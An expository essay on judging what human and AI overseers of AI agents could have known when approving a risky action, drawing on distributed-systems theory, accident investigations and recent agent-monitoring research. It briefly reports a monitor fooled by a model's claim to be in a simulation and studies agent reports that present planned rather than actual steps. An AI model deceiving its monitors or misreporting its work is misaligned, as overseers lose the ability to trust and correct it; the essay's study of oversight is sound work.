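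A cut consists of a stopping point in each process's log and everything up to those points. The cut is consistent if, for every event it includes, it also includes everything that happened before that event. A cut that includes a message's receipt but not its sending is therefore inconsistent.

Suppose the dashboard in the example last refreshed its agent panel at 14:04:15 and its approvals panel at 14:04:25. The screen would show a request waiting for approval next to an agent that appears not to have made one. A reader can detect the mismatch from the vectors, because the latest event on the approvals panel, (2,0,1), depends on two agent events and the agent panel shows only one.

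Chandy and Lamport's remedy uses a special message called a marker. A process records its own state, then sends a marker along each outgoing connection before it sends anything else. A process that receives its first marker records its state before it reads any later message on that connection. If every connection delivers messages in order, the recorded states form a consistent cut. A dashboard that polls each system on its own schedule is not guaranteed to produce one.

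A screenshot from 14:05 is good evidence of what the overseer saw but weaker evidence of what the systems were doing. If a reviewer reconstructs the true state of the systems at 14:05, the result may never have appeared on anyone's screen.

### The path test

The approval and everything that happened before it form a consistent cut. Its vector, (2,0,2), means the cut contains two events from the agent, none from the monitor and two from the overseer.

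Chandy and Misra proved in *How processes learn* (1985) that a process's knowledge of other processes depends on such chains of messages. In their asynchronous system, processes share no clock, and steps and messages can take arbitrarily long. A process knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible run that would look the same to that process. The theorem implies that if process q does not know a fact, and process p later knows that q knows it, then q must have communicated with p in the meantime, directly or through other processes.

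The monitor had not raised a flag before 14:04:30. The overseer could have known about a flag at 14:05:00 only if a chain of messages had run from the monitor to the overseer in those 30 seconds.

Deleting the flag and every event it could have affected from the run up to the approval leaves another possible run, because none of the remaining events depended on the deleted ones. The only difference is that the monitor is slower. The overseer's own events are identical in both runs, so the overseer could not have told the runs apart and therefore did not know about the flag.

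If no path of local steps and messages leads from a fact to the overseer's decision, the overseer could not have known that fact when deciding. With vector clocks, reviewers can check for such a path in one comparison. The flag is the monitor's first event, and the approval's entry for the monitor is 0, so no path leads from the flag to the approval.

Most incident logs have no vector clocks, but a reviewer can trace the paths by hand. The reviewer starts from the approval and lists every message that had reached the overseer. The reviewer then finds who sent each one and lists what had reached those senders before they sent it. Anything the search does not find fails the test. Identifiers that link a message's sending to its receipt make the search much easier.

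In the merged log of the original invented case, the "Destructive" label and the backup report fail the test, and the cost alert passes. The test gives the same result as visibility times but doesn't require comparing clocks on different machines.

The reviewer has to be careful about which fact to test. "The monitor has raised a flag" fails the test, but "the storage is shared" may pass, because the agent read the configuration file before it sent the approval request and could have passed that information to the overseer. The overseer might also have guessed that a flag was likely. Lamport allows for this, noting that before a message arrives, a process can know at most what another process was planning to do.

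### Causal order in traces of several agents

A path search becomes harder as the number of agents grows. *CoAgent* (2026) reports that one commercial system, Kimi Agent Swarm, coordinates up to a hundred agents on a single job. It also cites an audit of more than 200 multi-agent traces, which attributed over a third of the failures to misalignment between agents. Some of those agents had acted on the same resource without knowing about each other. In a merged log, the second agent's action would appear below the first agent's, and a reader could easily assume that the second agent had seen the first agent's action.

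*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example very close to the 14:05 approval. One agent tests a proposed code change, another checks it for security problems, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The Committer may merge only if the latest results visible to it are favourable and concern the current version of the change. A passing test result reaches the Committer. The testing agent then finds a failure, but its report is still in transit when the Committer merges the change. A monitor reading a log sorted by sending time would find the failure recorded before the decision and block the merge. An auditor reading the same log might conclude that the Committer had broken the rule, although it had followed the rule given the information it had.

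Bollig's software uses vector clocks to give each agent a running view of the latest events visible to it, and evaluates the rule from that view. A proof in Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, confirms that the method always gives the answer the definitions require. The evaluation measures how much running time and data the method adds. The added data could become a burden in large systems, because a full vector has one entry for every agent. *Token Coherence* (2026), a design for agents that share documents, supports vector clocks but by default relies on version numbers, which are enough when only one document is involved.

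*Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (2026) argues that a sequence of events captures causal relations only if each event records its causal parent. In its model, an agent that calls a subagent waits for the finished subtrace and attaches it at the point of the call. The model allows each event only one causal parent. That may be too few for the path test, since receiving a message has two immediate predecessors, the sending of that message and the receiver's previous event.

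The debugging tool in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) records a graph of which events depended on which, along with the sequence in which they occurred in that run. It uses the sequence only to match events when replaying the run, not as evidence of cause. This seems the right way to use the two kinds of order in incident records too.

These works show that a sorted trace can mislead and that better records are feasible. However, no one seems to have measured how often real merged traces list a fact before a decision it could not have influenced, so there is no good basis for estimating how many past reviews have made this mistake.

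### Where the path test can go wrong

The theorem assumes that a message may take any length of time. But if clocks agree closely and delays have a known limit, an overseer can learn from the absence of an expected message. Suppose the backup system in the invented case was set up to report every successful backup by 14:00, and its reports never took more than a minute to arrive. By 14:02, an overseer who had received nothing could conclude that either the backup or the reporting had failed. No path leads from the failure to the overseer, so anyone relying on the path test would wrongly excuse the approval.

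Chandy and Misra accept this limit and expect most of their results not to carry over to a model that includes time. They prove that without time-outs, one process can never be sure that another has failed. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the overseer was expecting a message by some deadline. The overseer could not have inferred a failure from the empty panel of backup failures in the earlier example, because a panel that lists only failures is also empty when all is well.

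People also communicate in ways the logs don't record. Lamport describes someone who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system may order the second request before the first because it has no record of the call. Similarly, if a colleague had phoned the overseer at 14:04 to say that the storage was shared, the overseer would have known, even though the logs contained no path. A missing path proves ignorance only if the logs cover every relevant channel, so reviewers need to ask about calls, chat messages and in-person conversations before relying on the test.

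Lamport shows that physical clocks will order such requests correctly if the clocks differ by less than the time the fastest message takes. A phone call takes seconds, so clocks that agree to within milliseconds would be accurate enough. But they would only order the two requests correctly, and would not record what the callers said.

A path from an event to a decision is necessary for the decision-maker to have known about the event, but it is not sufficient. In the example with the monitor, a path leads from the risky step to the approval because the agent took the step before it sent the request. The test therefore cannot rule out that the overseer knew about the step. But if the request read only "Approve clean-up of unused storage?", it did not mention the shared volume, and the overseer could have approved it without knowing about the step.

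## What it means to say that an overseer knew

Even when a message about a danger reaches an overseer, the overseer may not read it or may misread it. A reviewer who writes that the overseer "knew" could mean any of five things:

- Recorded: some system held a record of the fact.
- Retrievable: the overseer could have called up the record with the tools and permissions they had.
- Displayed: the record was on a screen or in a message in front of the overseer.
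- Noticed: the overseer took it in.
- Understood as a warning: the overseer saw that it mattered for the decision.

A merged log has one line for the fact in every case. The decision-time record is stricter, because it leaves out whatever the overseer could not have retrieved, but it can't show what the overseer noticed or understood. In the invented case, the four warnings had got this far by 14:05:

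| Warning | Recorded | Retrievable | Displayed | Noticed | Understood as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Destructive" label | No | No | No | No | No |
| Backup failure | Yes, on the backup machine | Only with access to that machine | No | No | No |
| Configuration file | Yes, in the trace | Only if an approver could open the trace | No | No | No |
| Cost alert | Yes | Yes | Yes, among 40 alerts | Unknown | Unknown |

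Each column needs its own kind of evidence. Permissions and software settings show what the engineer could have retrieved, and a saved copy of the screen shows what it displayed. Evidence that the engineer noticed something is weaker. A click on "acknowledge" proves little if the engineer clears alerts in batches. To judge what the engineer understood, a reviewer has to rely on what the engineer said and did next. An engineer who read the cost alert carefully might still have thought it signaled an expensive job and had no bearing on whether the storage was safe to delete.

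A person can also skip states, for example by hearing a warning over the phone that no system has recorded. An overseer that is a program processes everything it receives, so noticing hardly matters, but it can still misjudge what it processes. Anthropic's offline monitors had the trace of one break-in and missed it because they accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

### Whose knowledge?

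People also say that "the company knew" or "everyone knew". *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) separates several meanings of such claims, as applied to networks of computers. Its definition of knowledge is closely related to that of the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. Here too, a member of the network knows a fact φ if φ holds in every situation that would look the same to that member, so nobody can know something false, though they can believe it.

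For a group G, the main possibilities are:

- Distributed knowledge, D φ: someone who knew everything that each member knows would know φ.
- Someone knows, S φ: at least one member knows φ.
- Everyone knows, E φ: each member knows φ.
- Common knowledge, C φ: everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Each of these implies the ones above it in the list, so C φ → E φ → S φ → D φ, but the reverse implications can fail.

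Suppose an agent is about to delete volume 7, which is shared, and two employees each know half of this. Ana administers the storage and knows that the volume is shared, but hasn't seen the agent's deletion list. Ben has seen the list and knows that the volume is on it, but doesn't know who uses the volume.

| Situation | Possible, as far as Ana knows | Possible, as far as Ben knows |
|---|---|---|
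| Shared and on the list (the truth) | Yes | Yes |
| Shared but not on the list | Yes | No |
| Not shared but on the list | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No |

Ana can't rule out the second row and Ben can't rule out the third, so neither of them knows that there is any danger. Together, their information rules out every possibility except the true one, so the group has distributed knowledge of the warning.

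Halpern and Moses show that a group's distributed knowledge is exactly what a single agent would know if it had the views of all the members. A reader of a merged log is in that agent's position. Nobody had both Ana's 13:40 note about volume 7 and Ben's 14:02 copy of the list in front of them at 14:05, but a reader who sees both entries in the log easily connects them and wonders how anybody could have missed the danger.

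This log is misleading because it combines what different people could see. Both entries have correct times, and at least one employee could see each of them before the approval, so filtering by when an entry became visible to anyone at the company would remove neither. A reviewer has to build a separate decision-time record for Ana, for Ben and for whoever gave the approval.

If Ana had sent Ben a message at 14:03, Ben would have known about the danger, and the group would have moved from distributed knowledge to "someone knows", a change Halpern and Moses call fact discovery. The company may well be at fault for organising the work so that the two halves of the information couldn't be combined, but that doesn't support a finding that Ana or Ben ignored a warning.

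Both entries were in a log store that every employee could search, but this only made them retrievable, because employees don't know the contents of a log store until they read it. The company might argue that this access meant everyone knew. That argument would be right for a system that Halpern and Moses describe, in which computers share one memory and what each computer knows depends on the contents of that memory. In that system, distributed, individual and common knowledge all coincide.

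Common knowledge is much harder to achieve. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with two generals who will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn. General B receives the message, but A can't be sure of that, so B sends a confirmation. Now B can't be sure that the confirmation arrived. Each delivery adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", and no finite number of levels is enough. In general, when messages may fail to arrive, exchanging them can't create common knowledge that would not have existed without the exchange. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) offers a different definition, which can support similar reasoning in changing situations where traditional common knowledge does not arise.

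The difference between "everyone knows" and common knowledge can matter when there are two overseers. Both may know that the volume is shared, but each may say nothing because they assume the other is dealing with it. A review that concludes "everyone knew" would be accurate but would not explain why nobody acted.

The formal definition also credits a computer with everything that follows from its information, whether or not the computer has worked it out. By this standard, an engineer with 40 alerts on the screen would count as knowing all 40 and everything they jointly imply. Like the path test, the definition is therefore more reliable for showing that someone did not know something than for showing that they did.

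### What the agent had in its context

Reviewers can make the same mistake about the agent. At each step, a language model can use what it learned in training and the text it receives for that step, known as its context. If a long run exceeds the maximum context length, the scaffold may truncate the context by dropping the oldest text, or compact it by replacing earlier text with a summary. The stored trace may still contain the full text, including parts that were no longer in the model's context.

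Halpern and Moses consider two ways of describing a computer's knowledge, as depending on its complete history or only on its current state. Under the first, the computer never forgets. Under the second it may, because different histories can lead to the same state, and the state alone doesn't determine which one occurred. The complete history corresponds to the trace, and the current state corresponds roughly to the context.

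Suppose the agent in the invented case read the configuration file at 14:01, and at 14:03 the scaffold compacted the context, reducing the file to the line "Checked configuration files". At 14:04 the agent put the shared volume on its deletion list. A reviewer with the trace would see that the agent had read that the storage was shared and listed it for deletion anyway, which looks like an error of understanding. But the summary would have been the same if the file had listed the storage as unshared. The agent could not have told whether the storage was shared without opening the file again, so the fault lies at least partly in the scaffold.

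To check this, a reviewer needs the exact text that the model received at 14:04. OpenClaw's transcript does not preserve that text, although a company that records all of OpenTelemetry's optional message attributes might have it. Even then, finding a sentence in the context is only equivalent to finding that an alert was displayed, because models sometimes fail to use information in their context.

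### Local rationality

Research on accidents in aviation, medicine and industry offers some help in judging what human overseers noticed and understood. Much of it starts from the principle of local rationality, which holds that people do what is reasonable given their knowledge, goals, attention and resources at the time. *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) traces the principle to the economist Herbert Simon and draws on a 1994 work by David Woods, Leila Johannesen, Richard Cook and Nadine Sarter. On this view, an investigator who finds an action baffling should examine the person's situation more closely.

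Dekker, following Woods and colleagues, distinguishes available data from observable data. Data were available if an investigator can show they were physically present, and observable if the person could have picked them out given everything else that person was doing and attending to. The cost alert was available at 14:03. Whether it was observable depends on how it looked among the other alerts and what the engineer was busy with.

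Software engineers use "observability" to mean how well someone can infer a system's internal state from its outputs. In *Data Availability Isn't Observability*, Hebert argues that having plenty of data is better than nothing but is not the same as being able to see what a system is doing. For example, a company may store every trace its agents produce but show an approver only a one-line summary.

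Dekker warns investigators against cherry-picking, which means lifting fragments out of a long record and grouping them under a theme. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia. The official report partly attributed the crew's errors to haste. It quoted the captain asking the first officer to keep the speed up during the descent, and a four-second exchange ten minutes later in which the pilots accepted a more direct approach. Dekker objects that the fragments used to build this argument came from over half an hour of flying, during which the pilots' view of the situation changed and they had particular reasons for what they did at each point. The theme of hurry came from the investigators, who could then find evidence for it in the record.

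Micro-matching means comparing a piece of behaviour with a rule or fact that the investigator found afterwards. After the Cali crash, the aircraft's manufacturer listed the instruments that would have shown the crew that they were turning left, towards the mountains. Some of these depended on the crew's settings, such as the map display, which the pilots would have had to select, and a pointer that required them to tune in a particular radio beacon. Such a list shows that data were available, but can't explain why two trained pilots did not act on them.

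A reviewer of the 14:05 approval could easily do both. Pulling four warnings out of a day's log is cherry-picking if the selection depends on knowing about the deletion, and comparing the approval with the configuration file is micro-matching. Dekker proposes working forwards instead. The investigator lays out events in the plain language of the job, divides them into episodes if necessary, and establishes what the systems were doing and how they presented it. The investigator then identifies the person's goals, attention and active knowledge, and should introduce psychological terms only after that, with a trail back to the evidence.

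For the approval, this would mean finding out what else the engineer was handling and what a normal clean-up request looked like. If the previous fifty requests had used the same wording and had all been harmless, the engineer had reason to expect the same of this one. Dekker accepts that new evidence may still overturn the resulting account.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and its core was badly damaged. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, often called the Kemeny Commission, found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind events and lost some of the information when it jammed.

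With that delay, an alarm from 5:00 would have printed after 7:30. An investigator who sorts the printed alarms by event time gets a sequence that nobody in the control room had. The delay excuses the operators for not using that sequence, but not for misreading the panel instruments, which did not depend on the printer.

In the afternoon, control room staff noticed a critical reading but did not understand it. At 1:50 p.m. they heard a thud from a hydrogen explosion inside the containment building, and a strip chart in the control room recorded a pressure spike of 28 pounds per square inch. According to the President's Commission, a supervisor, Michael Ross, examined the chart within a minute or two and dismissed the spike as a possible instrument malfunction. Others thought the noise was a ventilation damper slamming. Nobody recognised the explosion until late the next day.

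That is only the commission's account. A later filing in the records of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, concerns whether a utility executive knew or should have known that the operators believed the spike indicated core damage. It reports a common argument that the operators knew enough about the reactor's condition to realise that the pressure increase was real. If so, they had understood much more than they later admitted. No chart or timestamp could settle this question, because both sides agree about what was on the chart.

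The next day, 29 March, shows how a merged timeline can make an honest mistake look like a lie. Late that afternoon Charles Gallina, an NRC inspector, told reporters that the danger was over for people living nearby. At 6:30 p.m. Gallina and a colleague received an analysis of the cooling water, which showed far more core damage than either had expected, and at 10:00 p.m. the colleague phoned the governor's office. The commission notes that conditions inside the plant had not changed in the meantime, only the NRC's awareness of them. A timeline that lists the core damage under 28 March, when it happened, would make Gallina appear to have concealed it.

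Other investigations had named operator error as the fundamental cause. The commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it looked for the fundamental causes elsewhere, including in whatever had confused the operators.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Officials first said the airliner had been descending towards the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus* then relayed an ABC report that the ship's computer records showed the plane climbing, and flying much more slowly than the crew had estimated.

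The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, includes a review of its findings by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the chairman, the ship's captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. A crew member then reported that it was descending. Within 20 to 30 seconds, Rogers decided to fire, when the aircraft was in fact above 13,000 feet. Three others on watch also believed that it was descending, but it is unclear whether they had concluded this independently. The inquiry could not reconcile the reports with the recorded data, and the chairman called this by far the most puzzling mistake.

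The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives an explanation for the reports of a descent. Rogers asked about the contact by its track number, 4474, but the computer had since given Flight 655 a different number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet, which was descending. The answer he received was about the jet. This may not explain every report of a descent, but it shows a risk of joining logs by identifier, since an identifier can refer to different things at different times.

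The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had judged the contact to be a civilian airliner. He didn't pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture. Someone in the US force had therefore reached the right answer before the missiles were launched, but that doesn't mean Rogers had. Rogers believed that the aircraft was descending, but he didn't know it, because the belief was false. He got it from a crew he had to rely on.

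Captain Rogers's belief that the aircraft was hostile is a defense against the charge of deliberate murder. Iran had accused the United States of shooting down the airliner on purpose, and the inquiry rejected this because of that belief, according to a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The belief also makes the recorded altitude a poor basis for condemning Rogers, who had less than five minutes to decide while directing a gun battle.

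Rogers's belief doesn't explain the false reports. The chairman found no culpable conduct aboard, but recommended that a senior officer on watch confirm important reports, such as a falling altitude. He also suggested adding "ascending" or "descending" to the ship's large display. The altitude data were available, in Dekker's sense, but the display did little to make the trend observable.

A correct report might not have saved the plane. The chairman doubted that altitude alone would have changed the decision, because the plane had taken off from an airfield that the military also used, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered warnings. But he was a senior officer judging his own service, and he held Iran principally responsible.

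### Does local rationality excuse too much?

The chairman defended the decision as well as explaining it. He wrote that, given what was in Rogers's mind, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". Critics of local rationality worry about this step from saying that a decision made sense to the person who made it to saying that it was right.

Dekker argues that what people do must make sense to them, or they would not do it. As worded, this is open to objection, because it is also true of reckless people. An engineer who approves every request unread to leave early is acting sensibly, given that goal. The principle fits every action, so it can't distinguish a careful overseer from a careless one. If the engineer's approval made sense in the circumstances, the manager's decision to save money on the approval screen presumably did too, and then nobody seems to be responsible.

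Some doctors have raised a similar objection to blameless reviews in hospitals. In *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009), Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued that most errors come from flawed systems, but that hospitals should penalise clinicians who repeatedly ignore a sound and workable rule, such as washing their hands.

Defenders reply that the critics have misread the principle. Psych Safety's *Local Rationality* describes it as a claim about perspective, which does not imply that the decision was objectively correct. On this view, an action that looks irrational is a sign that the observer isn't seeing the situation as the person saw it. This answer seems fair, but it means that the principle alone can't be used to judge the decision. That also requires a standard of care, and with it a view about what the person should have known.

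People sometimes cause their own ignorance. If the engineer in the invented case had muted all cost alerts at 13:30 because they were distracting, the engineer would not have known about the 14:03 alert. The muting would have made sense at the time, but the engineer would still be responsible for it.

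## How merging, labelling, selecting and summarising change the record

By the time a reviewer opens the log of the 14:05 approval, other people and programs have already processed its records, whether by merging, overwriting, labelling, selecting or summarising them. Every line can be accurate and the log can still lack what the reviewer needs to tell what information the overseer had at the time.

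| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Logs from several systems, each with its own readers | One list in order of event time | Who could see each entry, and from when |
| Overwriting | Successive values of a field | The latest value | Earlier values, including the one on the screen |
| Labelling | A record and a later judgement about it | The record with the judgement attached | The time of the judgement |
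| Selecting | Everything recorded before the harm | The entries that seem connected with it | The noise around those entries, and similar entries from days when nothing went wrong |
| Summarising | The selected entries and the outcome | A short account | Most of the entries, and sometimes their order |

The losses can compound. A reviewer who searches the merged log for "destructive" finds the agent's 13:55 trace only because a classifier attached that word to it at 14:31.

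### Merging: the Challenger temperature chart

Sorting by event time put the backup report above the approval, even though the report arrived too late to affect it. Merging can also combine facts that nobody had together at the time, such as Ana's note and Ben's copy of the deletion list. The best-known dispute about this kind of merging is over a chart of temperatures.

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because its rubber-like O-rings failed to seal. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F. The forecast for the launch was 26 to 29°F. NASA asked the company to reconsider, and Morton Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

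Edward Tufte, a statistician known for work on displaying data, later blamed the engineers' charts for the decision to launch Challenger. The 13 charts gave the temperatures of only two flights. In *Visual Explanations*, Tufte plotted O-ring damage against temperature for the earlier flights. Damage was worse on colder flights, and the temperature forecast for Challenger's launch was far lower than on any of them. Tufte argued that nobody would have dared to launch after seeing the full plot. AskTog's *From Tog on Software Design* agreed that Tufte's slide "would have saved the astronauts".

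Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, and others who defended them replied that the engineers could not have drawn Tufte's plot. They had O-ring temperatures for two flights, 53°F in January 1985 and 75°F that October. In September 1985 Boisjoly had asked for the air temperatures at earlier launches and other data that might explain the damage, but he received none of it. Most of the temperatures in the plot are air temperatures, which can differ a good deal from O-ring temperatures. At the January 1985 launch the air was at 64°F, but the rings were at an estimated 53°F after days of cold.

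Tufte also knew which variable to plot. Before the accident, the engineers suspected other causes too, including the putty that protected the joints and the air pressure used to test the seals, which a chart with temperature on the horizontal axis leaves out.

Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, and the reply does not fully settle what data could have been retrieved. Another critic has argued that Thiokol and NASA both had field data before the launch that would have supported a simple analysis. Even so, an engineer whose request goes unanswered for four months is in a different position from one who never asks. The engineers also recommended against the launch, so the missing chart is at most evidence that they could have argued better, not that they overlooked the danger.

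### Overwriting

The cost alert whose severity changed from "notice" to "critical" after the deletion was a case of overwriting. Grouping repeated alerts can have the same effect. Suppose the cost alert fired twice before 14:05 and 15 more times afterwards, and the alerting tool combined them into one entry that read "Cost alert, first seen 14:03, 17 occurrences". The start time and the count are both correct, but a reader would easily think that the overseer had approved the clean-up after 17 alerts had fired.

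Permissions are another field where the latest value can mislead. In one test task from *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026), an approver gives an agent permission at step 1 to rename something, then withdraws it at step 3. If the company's system stored only the current status, "not approved", an agent that did the renaming at step 2 with valid approval would appear to have acted without it.

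### Labelling and label leakage

Label leakage, a closely related mistake in machine learning, occurs when a predictive model is trained on information that would not be available when it has to predict.

Suppose the company wants a model that predicts harmful approvals. It builds a table with one row for each past approval, a column recording whether harm followed, and columns of inputs for the model. If one of those inputs is the "Destructive" label, the model may do very well in testing, because the label was based on the whole run, including the deletion. The model would do much worse in live use, because the label doesn't exist when a request arrives.

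The usual remedy is a point-in-time join. For an approval at time t, it takes the latest version of each value that was available by then:

x(t) = x_k, where k is the version with the largest a_k ≤ t

Here a_k is the time when version k became available. This amounts to running a separate as-of query for each row, using that row's cut-off time.

Engineers tend to discover leakage when the model performs worse than expected in live use. Incident reviewers get no such correction, because nobody can test how they would have done in the overseer's position at 14:05. Canale and Soulis (2026) ran a similar test on AI models in *ReplayRCA*, and one of the best models at diagnosing failed runs afterwards was the weakest of five at stopping them live.

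Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, use a simple version of the remedy. Part of their benchmark consists of real coding sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. In an illustrative example, the agent deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep. A monitor sees only the record before the objection and must pick out the decision that the user should have checked. Human reviewers confirmed that this part of the record contained the supporting evidence. The expected answers still come from the objection, so the test can measure whether a monitor finds the disputed decision, but not whether a careful person would have singled it out without knowing that the user would object.

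The label "error" in a timeline is often backdated too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms much later. An annotator who has seen how a run ended can mark an early step as the first error, even though an overseer watching that step may have had no evidence of a problem.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) collects 22 incidents from one agent system, each with a "silent phase" in which the system was failing while every automated indicator stayed green. The term "silent phase" is helpful because it describes what the indicators showed. If a timeline labelled the same period "system failing", a reader might wonder why nobody reacted.

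Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking labels against human annotations on runs not used to develop the labelling rules. They also withheld each run's grade from the AI judges they used to find benchmark tasks with faulty grading. Withholding the outcome is harder in an incident review, where the trace usually shows the damage, but a labeller could at least work from a trace that stops at the decision.

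### Selecting: signals and noise

Reviewers usually start from the harm and search backwards, for example for every entry that mentions the deleted volume. This is a sensible way to look for causes, but it leaves out the other 39 alerts from that hour, so the cost alert stands out as it never did on the overseer's screen.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made this problem famous in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, a study of why Japan's attack of 7 December 1941 surprised the United States. *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), published by RAND, where she worked, summarises the cause as a failure to see the signals amid the noise. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, US intelligence had indications that Pearl Harbor was a possible target, but others pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made the country less alert, and planners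 found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

After the attack, anyone can separate the clues about Pearl Harbor from those about Siberia, but on 6 December they were still mixed together.

Noise doesn't excuse every failure to warn, since analysts are supposed to weigh conflicting signals. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models the analyst's choice between raising an alarm and waiting to learn more. The choice depends on the signals and on how probable each scenario was before the signals arrived. Incident reviews often leave out that prior probability.

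### Selecting: a base-rate calculation

Suppose that harm follows 1 in 2,000 approvals, and that a certain alert comes before 90% of the harmful approvals and 10% of the harmless ones. Over 20,000 approvals, the expected numbers are:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No harm | 1,999 | 17,991 | 19,990 |
| Total | 2,008 | 17,992 | 20,000 |

The chance of harm given an alert is 9 out of 2,008, or about 0.45%. Bayes' theorem gives the same figure:

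P(harm | alert) = (0.9 × 0.0005) / (0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.9995) ≈ 0.0045

Overseers who saw the alert approved 2,008 times, and 1,999 of those approvals turned out fine. But a file of incidents contains only the cases that ended in harm, and the alert appears in nine out of ten of them. A reviewer who reads ten such cases might well conclude that the alert was a reliable sign of danger and that the overseers who approved were careless.

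The incident file also doesn't show how often the alert is false. If the alert came before half of all harmless approvals, the file would be the same, but the chance of harm given an alert would fall to 0.09%. If it came before only 1% of them, the chance would rise to 4.3%.

Approving may still have been wrong. With these figures, harm is about nine times as likely after an alert as it is for an average approval. Stopping every request that followed an alert would prevent nine harmful approvals and cause 1,999 needless stops, or about 222 for each harm prevented. If a stop takes five minutes and the harm is the loss of a company's data, the stops are probably worthwhile. The case against the overseer would then rest on how easy it was to check, and the fact that the alert preceded nine incidents in ten would add little to it.

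A reviewer needs the harmless approvals to work any of this out. Kirgis and colleagues advise analysts of agent logs to count how often a label appears under each outcome, then compute a risk ratio, which is the chance of the outcome with the label divided by the chance without it. In this example, the risk ratio for harm is about 80. A reviewer can't do either step with incidents alone, but a random sample of ordinary approvals from the same weeks would be enough for a rough estimate.

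### Summarising

The writer of an incident summary nearly always knows how the incident ended, and this affects their choice of words. A summary of the invented case might read: "The engineer approved the clean-up despite a failed backup and a destructive classification." Both facts are in the log, but "despite" falsely implies that the engineer had them at 14:05. "Ignored", "missed" and "failed to act on" can imply the same thing.

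AI models now write many such summaries. *SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested 14 models on 90 incidents based on published reports. An AI pipeline generated a log and a reference summary for each incident, and the logs averaged 56,000 entries. The models had to describe each incident phase by phase and name its root cause. Two AI judges then scored the answers against the reference summary from 0 to 1.

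The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.73 on average, just under the 0.75 that Iakovlev and colleagues treat as reliable. Newer models have since overtaken it and would probably score higher, but the pattern of errors may persist. The strongest models were close to perfect at the overall diagnosis, but usually levelled off between 0.7 and 0.8 on the timeline and on supporting their claims with log entries. In the cases with the weakest support, GPT-5.4 had mostly left out or misread the critical evidence. Errors in the timeline matter more for judging the overseer than for fixing the fault, which mainly requires the diagnosis.

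The benchmark guards against one kind of hindsight. The model that writes the reference summary works from a full description of the incident, which may include faults that no log recorded, so its instructions limit it to what the logs could reveal. This keeps out facts that were never visible, but it doesn't separate facts that were visible before a decision from those that became visible later.

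Nor would a check on timestamps. *DeepFaith* (2026), a system that writes reports on cyberattacks, measures the temporal consistency of a report with n events as

C = (1/n) Σ 1[timestamp(eᵢ) is in the evidence]

and also requires the events to be in chronological order. A report that listed the four warnings and then the 14:05 approval would get a perfect score, because all five timestamps are in the merged log and the order is right.

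A summary can also get the timeline right and leave out much of the record. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) reports that AI summaries of mental health records placed about 95% of events correctly in time but omitted roughly half of the concepts in the source. The automated judge could not detect the omissions because it scored only the claims in the summaries. In the 14:05 case, a summary could give every time correctly and still omit the 39 other alerts.

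Some overseers see only summaries of an agent's earlier steps. The monitor in *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) watches agents that operate a computer through its screen. After each action, a language model writes a short description of what changed. The monitor reads these descriptions instead of the earlier screenshots, so they are its only record of past steps at decision time. They can't contain hindsight about the run, because the model writes them as the run proceeds.

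### What agents report about their own work

When a coding agent finishes a task, it normally writes a report, which may be all that the developer reads. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such reports with the logged actions from 5,851 real sessions. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Brevity explains much of this, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims.

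They also tested whether the order of events in a report followed what the agent had done or what it had planned to do. Let C(R, X) be the length of the longest sequence of steps that report R shares with X in the same order, divided by the number of steps in R. With P for the plan and L for the log, the measure is

Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test. It instead edits, tests and then reads, but reports the steps in the planned order. The report matches the plan, so C(R, P) = 1. Only "edit, test" appears in the same order in the report and the log, so C(R, L) = 2/3 and Rep = 1/3.

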